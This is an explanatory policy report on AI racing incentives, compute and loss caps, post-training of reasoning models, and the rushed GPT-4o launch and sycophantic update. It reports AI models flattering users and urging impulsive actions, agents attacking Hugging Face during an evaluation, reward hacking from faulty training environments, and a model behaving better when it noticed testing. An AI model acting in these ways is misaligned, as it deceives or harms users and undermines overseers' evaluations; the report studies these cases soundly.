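The first row of the table contains assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies use half their compute for capabilities research, and set κ to make the model match that assumption. The other rows show what follows if those figures are right.

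The 6% in particular depends on a strange assumption, that companies leave almost all their compute to customers for nearly six years and still double it every six months. By the end, 0.06% of a company's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start. It's hard to see who would pay for that growth while the models hardly improved. A one-year limit is closer to anything governments have discussed, and in the table it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

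### One company's restraint

If one company limits research to 0.06% of its compute, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three companies were bound by the same limit. If one company limits research to 10% instead, the probability falls only to 68%, which is 30% of the reduction from a 10% limit on all three.

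In Gan's model, if one of the three developers stops, its rivals carry on at a somewhat lower speed and the world is 18 percentage points safer. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that if one developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the model, that argument is mostly right about the pace but too pessimistic about the danger. However, the company that stops gets only a share of the added safety and gives up most of its chance of winning the prize. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

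When a company holds back slightly, its two rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times the value of the business that each company keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline the prize is exactly three times that value, so the rivals don't respond when the company holds back slightly and slow down only when it holds back a lot.

### More safety research and the White House accord

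In Gan's model, racing companies speed up when they are required to do more safety research. When every company's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of its compute, the companies raise their capabilities research from 50% to 75%. Better safety knowledge leaves less danger for another month's delay to remove, so the companies gain less by delaying.

But they don't cancel out the benefit. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, a slightly larger improvement than one company achieves by almost stopping. In a related test, Gan makes safety research more productive instead of giving it more compute, and the companies lose between a quarter and a third of the safety gain by going faster. Someone who wants safer AI should still want the extra safety research, even though it doesn't relieve the racing pressure. Under a common rule, the same 25% share would bring the risk down to about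 4%.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race, and each company still faces a hurdle of 8.3% a month. The audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, within the range just described. Turning them into law would make them binding but wouldn't change what a company gains from going faster.

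Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that safety work never delays a launch or a training run. If an auditor could stop a company until it met a standard, the audit would work like the safety gates that Leicht describes, and careless companies would be slower than careful ones. The accord has no penalties, so Gan is probably right about it, but the result doesn't extend to every system of audits.

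### If the danger is lower

Many researchers would reject a 75% chance of catastrophe, so Gan repeats the calculation with 25%. Gan still assumes that the companies race at 50%. A common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing company's hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle for the common rule.

The prize also explains less of the racing when the starting probability is lower. Companies in this model race because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger. The effects of these two causes multiply, so each one's measured contribution depends on which Gan removes first. At a starting probability of 75%, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, an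 average of 65%. At 25%, the figures are 69% and 20%, an average of 44%.

In the model, companies that believe the risk is below about 12% would put more than half their compute into capabilities research even without a race, because they want their money sooner and other people bear most of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. If company leaders privately believe similar figures, making the prize smaller won't slow them down much.

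### What commoditisation does to the prize

Gan doesn't discuss commoditised capability, so applying the model to it is an interpretation. If cheap models soon match whatever the leader sells, the prize may be smaller because arriving first earns less, or a lead may be less decisive because customers can easily move to a later model. Halving either the prize's share of industry value or the decisiveness of a lead lowers the racing hurdle from about 8.3% to 4.5% and the probability of catastrophe to 49%. That is nearly as good as the result of a common rule with a one-year limit, and it doesn't require an agreement.

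Cheap models could also have the opposite effect. The formula uses the prize as a share of total value, which includes the ordinary business that every surviving company keeps. If open models reduce that ordinary business but not the prize, the prize's share rises. When ordinary business falls to a third of its baseline value, the share rises from 50% to 75%. The companies then put 95% of their compute into capabilities research, the maximum in the model, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81%. If the prize and the ordinary business shrink in proportion, the share stays the same, and so do the compute split and the risk.

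Whether cheap near-frontier models relieve racing pressure therefore depends on which kind of income they destroy. The price competition of 2026 mostly threatens income from work that open models can already do. That looks like income from the ordinary business, which is the unfavourable case. But the prize in the model comes at the end of the takeoff period, and today's prices are weak evidence of what leadership will be worth then.

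The same conflict appears in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Cheap AI models lower the leader's safety by bringing the follower closer, but they also raise it by reducing what a company loses by coming second. In the earlier example, if the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

Open publication reduces racing more than cheap models do. If every company publishes all its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, and the race ends. Each company's research then advances all of them equally, so a company that speeds up brings forward its own payoff and the shared danger in the same proportion. It therefore weighs the whole danger, as it would under a common rule, and in Gan's model the companies slow to the same 0.06%.

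Today's open-weight releases fall far short of this. A developer can publish a model's parameters and keep the methods secret, and the strongest models aren't released with open weights. Gan notes that delaying publication gives the publisher a head start again, that private research restores the incentive to hurry, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic companies publish.

### Customers are missing from the model

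In Gan's model, companies give customers compute during the takeoff period, but the revenue doesn't count toward the payoff each company tries to maximise until that period is over. The model also has no prices or release dates. As a result, it cannot show competition moving to deployment. When a common rule cuts capabilities research to 0.06%, the companies give customers about 95% of their compute but don't compete for those customers.

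This leaves out a lot. When safety takes 25% of compute and capabilities research takes 75%, for example, no compute is left to serve customers. No real company could run that way for long. A company that needed revenue would keep serving customers, and might race less as a result. If a limit closed off research, it would also have a reason to compete for customers on price, speed or loosely supervised agents.

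Safety is also fixed in Gan's model, so a company can't skip a test or shorten a deadline. It can be careless only by going faster. Armstrong and colleagues' model lets teams cut safety but, unlike Gan's, has no limit on research, so neither model can show whether a limit would give testers more time. Gan also doesn't distinguish pretraining from post-training. The common rule covers all capabilities research, so the good results in the table don't apply to a cap that covers only large training runs.

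Gan says the numbers are illustrations, and some depend heavily on the assumed length of the takeoff period. If racing companies would get through that period in less than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed 50% share. If Gan keeps κ fixed and shortens the period to a year, the companies race at the maximum of 95%. The large difference between a common rule and one company's restraint is more reliable than the 27% figure because it comes from the structure of the problem. A company loses its place in the race if it delays alone, but not if its rivals must delay too.

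### More companies and more compute

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put more of them into speed and less into safety, and disaster becomes more likely.

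There is also a critical number of companies, below which reaching AGI is worth more to a company than it risks. When there are more companies than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, is that a catastrophe will hurt a company whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. This kind of racing is bleaker than the kind in Gan's model, and it might explain why some executives warn about AI while building it.

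The critical number also matters for limits on compute. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on which side of the critical number the number of companies falls. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few companies, more resources may make the race safer, since developers can do safety work alongside capabilities research. If so, limiting the total compute of two or three leading companies could reduce their safety work as well as their capabilities research. A rule like Gan's avoids this because it limits only the share of compute used for capabilities research.

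Adding competitors increases the danger in Gan's model too, though there each new company brings its own compute. Going from two companies to four raises the hurdle from 5% to 10.6% a month and the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. An open-weight developer that became a serious contender for the prize would therefore increase the racing pressure, even if its cheap models were reducing everyone's profits.

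The two models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. According to UChicago Harris, a company that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partway even when one company almost stops, and if the prize is smaller than in the baseline, a small slowdown by one company makes the others speed up. Both accounts depend on rivals believing the commitment, and Anthropic's withdrawn promise has made that harder.

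### When companies can watch and respond

Gan's companies each choose one research share for the whole takeoff period. A company therefore can't punish a rival for cheating, which explains why promises fail. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any moment and see what the other is doing. These companies sometimes hold back out of self-interest alone, without any agreement or government involvement.

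In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable company's capability does not exceed the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible, and its probability may grow as the gap widens. Pacing here means letting capability rise exactly as fast as safety knowledge.

Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. The companies' choices depend on how it compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is how fast a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as the rival improves. In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

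If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the two companies can't keep pacing, because either would do better by racing. Above 1, pacing is stable but permanent racing isn't, because a company would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival never slowed. Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and permanent racing are stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

An agreement would be most useful in this middle range. It would only have to convince each company that its rival will hold back, but will start racing again if the company doesn't hold back too. It could do this without making racing unprofitable. A leader also loses fairly little by trying. In the example, if it slows down and its rival keeps racing, it gets about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

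Faster safety progress reduces racing pressure in this model, whereas in Gan's model extra safety makes the companies race harder. When safety knowledge advances faster, two companies that pace themselves to it can also improve their products faster, so they gain less by racing. The difference between the models suggests that safety research relieves racing pressure when companies have tied their speed to it, but may not otherwise.

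All this requires the companies to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a company keeps a new model hidden for a while before deploying it. The company can then race in secret and be well ahead by the time its rival finds out. If safety advances at half of top speed, a company that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of racing. Pacing never works if the danger is low, and it survives any delay if the danger is high enough. In the middle range, it survives only if the hidden period is short enough.

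The longer a company tests a model before release, therefore, the longer its rivals go without knowing what it has, which was six months in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies, so that others learn about internal progress without waiting for a launch. In their model, a hidden AI system causes no harm until it is deployed, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the model probably understates the need for such evaluators.

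This advice can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information could make teams more reckless. Their teams learn how close the race is and have no agreement to protect, whereas each company in Fudenberg and Koh's model learns whether the other has kept to the agreed pace. An evaluator could confirm that a company has kept to that pace without publishing detailed scores that show exactly how small the leader's advantage is.

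## Reasoning models and progress without a larger training run

The formal models treat capabilities research as a single activity, so they can't represent effort moving from one kind of training to another. OpenAI's pretraining, for example, barely improved between 2023 and late 2025, but its models became far more capable because the company shifted its effort to post-training and to letting models reason for longer.

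The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining. The stall came from a technical obstacle rather than an agreement, but it had roughly the effect that a successful limit on pretraining would have. It is therefore good evidence of how a developer pursues progress when it can't scale up pretraining.

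### o1 and o3

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Using more computation to answer each problem raised o1's score further without more training. It scored 83% when it made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

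The next model, o3, came out in April 2025. OpenAI said it had trained o3 with about ten times as much compute as o1, this time by scaling up reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss shows how little of this came from better pretraining. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of one) in a text, then averaging the results. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

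Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the data by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives figures for more models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
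| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only within each company. GPT-4.5 is the exception among the OpenAI models. It was a larger model with clearly better pretraining, but it scored 12 points below o3.

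Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

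### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI kept its method secret. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, and Guo and colleagues gave a fuller account that September in the journal Nature. They started from V3-Base, a model that DeepSeek had already pretrained, and ran it through a loop:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, usually in mathematics or programming, and an instruction to write out its reasoning first.
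2. It writes 16 separate attempts.
3. Simple programs score each attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. They also check that the attempt follows the required format.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the 16 and adjusts the model's parameters, so that better attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely.
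5. The loop starts again with new problems, 32 at a time, for 10,400 rounds.

The size of the adjustment depends on an attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the problem adds nothing to the model's training.

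Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common answer among many attempts was used.

DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 itself DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 examples of good reasoning, added 200,000 on other tasks, and fine-tuned on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The ordinary chat version of V3 scored 39% on the AIME, 59% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and 36% on a programming test. R1 scored 80%, 72% and 66% on the same tests, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79%, 76%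 and 63%.

DeepSeek also published what each stage cost, assuming that an hour on one of its chips rents for $2.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Ordinary post-training of V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing fine-tuning examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
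| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

These figures exclude salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so nobody could have built R1 from scratch for $294,000. But they show the cost of the last step for someone who already has the base model. The three R1 stages took about 5% as many chip hours as training V3.

### How quickly rivals followed

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1, and Google released one in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, and let anyone download the weights. xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models by the end of February.

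Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes, that only OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, rivals could copy the product within months but needed much longer to get the full benefit of the method.

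A lead in post-training therefore seems to be worth less than the leader might hope, which should reduce the prize for getting there first. But entering the contest is cheap, and both Gan's model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict more racing with more contenders.

### What a rule in FLOP misses

A rule that counts only pretraining FLOP would not count R1's reasoning training, while a rule that counts all training would count it as a small addition to V3. Neither rule would count the compute that raised o1's score from 74% to 93%, because OpenAI used it after training had finished.

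Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the European Union's AI Act nor a revoked American executive order attached any duty to inference. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the order required reports above 10^26. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model samples many answers and reasons at length. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding an existing one.

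A company pays for inference every time a model answers, so it can't afford a thousand attempts at every customer's question. But it can afford them for a few valuable problems in its own research, and this use most worries people who want to slow frontier AI development.

Signatories can't control who post-trains a model with open weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen, a much smaller open model from another Chinese company, Alibaba, on examples from R1, and the fine-tuned model scored 73% on the AIME. By March 2026, companies that had never pretrained a frontier model were post-training open models for commercial use. AI Daily Brief's *Anthropic Accidentally Revealed Their Most Powerful Model Ever* (2026), a podcast summary, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, applied reinforcement learning to the open Kimi K2.5 and got a model that beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at lower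 cost. The summary doesn't name the test, and Cursor had the advantage of data from its own users, so this is probably a narrow win on programming, but a narrow win is enough to take customers from a frontier company.

An agreement can cover post-training by its signatories, as the draft US-China treaty does, but not post-training by people who have already downloaded a model. Ansari notes that even if these people train away the model's safeguards, controls on the platform that hosts it can remain in place.

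### Better methods under a fixed cap

Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put models evaluated on different benchmarks on a common scale, which let them compare how much training it took to reach the same capability in different years. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

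Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP to prevent a model that would take 10^27 today. At a sixfold yearly improvement, that model would need 10^27 / 6^t FLOP after t years, which reaches the cap when 6^t = 10, or after about 15 months. If the model needs only twice the permitted amount today, the cap delays it by less than five months. If it needs a hundred times the permitted amount, the delay is about two and a half years. To stay equally strict, the agreement would have to divide its limit by six every year.

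The estimate could be too high for a world with a cap, because researchers find some improvements through large experiments and a cap would rule out the largest. If the improvement were threefold a year, the 15 months would become 25.

At the end of 2026 it became clear that a cap of 10^26 FLOP would be too loose. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's loss record in reply to OpenAI's. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used far less. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if nothing limited the speed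 of its research.

In early 2025, by contrast, Anthropic expected its future models to be much bigger. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. California's and New York's laws on frontier models both use 10^26 as their threshold. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for thresholds of 10^25.

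Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress, and that larger training runs and more data account for the rest. If so, a limit on the size of runs directly affects only the smaller share. It affects progress in algorithms only to the extent that it hinders experiments, which is one reason some people would rather cap research compute.

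### Pretraining speeds up again

OpenAI's own record is evidence that a limit on pretraining would still achieve something. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

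Capability indices don't show an equally sharp turn. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. gw attributes the acceleration itself to OpenAI solving its pretraining problems around March 2026, applying two years of accumulated research at once and scaling up with computing power it already had. On that reading, 2026 was a year of catching up and the pace won't last.

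Either way, a limit on loss would have stopped some progress in 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In November, OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the 2026 pace, or in about a year and a half at the earlier pace.

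It is less clear whether a limit on FLOP would have stopped the same progress. Unlike a limit on loss, it restricts a developer only if the improvement needs a larger training run, and OpenAI didn't publish its training compute alongside the losses.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They judge it good but worse than other ways of pacing, partly because companies could game it.

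Kaplan makes the same complaint in more detail. A company could change how it ends a training run, or use a different training objective, and get a higher loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by cheating. Even honest figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any common limit than OpenAI's.

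### How far post-training can go on a frozen base

If a limit did freeze pretraining, its value would depend on how much developers could still improve their existing models. OpenAI gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3 with almost unchanged pretraining. In Mowshowitz's reading, that kind of progress continued until late 2025. The room for improvement is therefore large, but nobody knows how large, because OpenAI began improving its base models again before exhausting it.

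There are reasons to expect this kind of progress to end. The training loop that produced R1 learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, so the base model must sometimes succeed before training can improve it. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on the smaller Qwen model, which then scored only 47% on the AIME, against 78% for R1-Zero. The same small model did much better when it was trained on R1's examples. A developer with a weak base model may therefore gain more from training on a stronger model's examples than from more reinforcement learning.

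Compute also limits how far post-training can grow. R1's post-training took 147,000 chip hours. Ten times that would be about half of V3's total, which a company could manage, but a hundred times would be about five times V3's total. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. For similar reasons, it forecasts that this growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. At that point a cap on total training FLOP would start to restrain post-training too, though a cap on pretraining alone never would.

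The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then two to three times faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it covers only about a year before reasoning models. If the base model were frozen, AI might still improve quickly at programming but slowly at work that is hard to grade. That would do little to ease worries about AI speeding up AI research, because much of that research is programming.

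### Whether safety work suffered

Effort clearly moved to post-training. It doesn't follow that companies moved their corner-cutting there as well, and the evidence for that is thinner.

The best evidence concerns o3, which testers had days to evaluate, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it relied more on automated tests because advances in reasoning allowed faster releases, so the move to post-training did shorten the time available for testing each model. But no limit on pretraining was in place, and OpenAI might have hurried just as much with a series of larger models.

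DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 described a final round of training for harmlessness but reported no safety evaluation. The version published in Nature included one, but it came out eight months after the model was available to download. DeepSeek may have tested R1 earlier without publishing the results. If it didn't, a developer catching up through post-training released its model before checking its safety, as would be expected under racing pressure.

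At Anthropic, the trouble lies in reinforcement learning. The company runs thousands of training environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of awarding points. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy training teaches the model to earn points in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A company in a hurry has a reason to check each environment less carefully, but anyone who builds thousands of them will make mistakes, and Anthropic hasn't said that haste caused these faults.

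Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would make this worse even if every company were careful, because developers would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. He compares four recent Claude models on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so behaviour improved as the base model got stronger. He says the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

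OpenAI's findings support limiting pretraining. As pretraining loss falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too, and he considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk. He is well placed to judge, but he also works for a company that the limit would restrict. Neither company has run the experiment that would settle the question: bringing a small base model and a large one to the same capability and testing which is easier to control.

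## GPT-4o: a rushed launch and a rushed update

A limit on training would leave companies free to compete over launch dates, features and daily users. OpenAI faced that kind of competition with GPT-4o twice within a year, when it launched the model in May 2024 and when it released an update in April 2025. Both episodes are evidence of the competition that would remain under a limit, though they are not strictly displacement, because no agreement restrained training in either year.

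### The launch in May 2024

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model people could talk to by voice, on Monday 13 May. The Information wrote the next morning that OpenAI may have drawn some attention away from Google, whose annual developer conference was about to start.

According to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished, OpenAI's leaders set the May launch date, and some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through their tests to meet it. The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply them under its new Preparedness Framework. The testers fitted them into a single week, although employees complained, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources.

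A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars recruiting human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The spokesperson also said OpenAI would allow more time in future, but a year later some testers had only days to test o3.

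The fallback is a decent answer to the charge of recklessness, because a bad result would have changed what OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. However, the fallback depended on someone noticing a bad result, and the team had warned the advisory group that reviewed its findings that it would have little time to do so.

The single week was also only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March until late June, from about two months before the launch to six weeks after it.

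The claim that OpenAI hurried because of Google comes mainly from a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege that chief executive Sam Altman moved the launch up to compete with Google. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that, according to their complaint, this "made proper safety testing impossible". PPC Land adds that the new date was one day before Google's event. The timing is consistent with the claim, but the Post's sources described pressure to meet a date without explaining why the leaders had chosen it. Longer catastrophic-risk testing also probably wouldn't have found the fault the family alleges, because those tests didn't check for harm to vulnerable users.

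### The update in April 2025

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after the launch, and on 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made the model flatter users, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the sycophancy arose. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets.

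The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the model's memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how changing the weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins, 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins, 0.75 to 0.70, and training makes flattery more likely even though nobody intended it.

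OpenAI's checks didn't stop the update. It generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour, but none of the ones used to decide launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI reserves red-teaming and tests for catastrophic risk for possible frontier models and risky new features, so a routine update can reach customers without them. Some of the in-house experts who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of customers in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with everyone else's, and these customers liked it.

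*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Some experts had a bad feeling about the update, but its test results were good, and OpenAI launched it.

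Complaints began at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It restored a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

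Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over such faults, which is some evidence that the first promise had an effect.

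The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic consisted entirely of post-training, so a cap on training size would have affected it as little as it would have affected DeepSeek's R1.

### Competition or ordinary optimisation

OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account. A company with no competitors could have made the same mistake if it had rewarded its model for pleasing people and then picked the version they returned to most. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy is a problem across the industry and has no easy fix. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test isn't good evidence of a rush either, because Anthropic had built one in 2022 and OpenAI had about three years to do the same. However, a company that is always in a hurry can put off that kind of work for years.

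The case for competition as a cause rests on why OpenAI cared so much about daily use. The company needed billions of dollars from investors and was competing directly with Google, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important metric. But OpenAI had been measuring usage since early 2023, as most consumer software companies do, and its product managers had their own reasons for wanting the figures.

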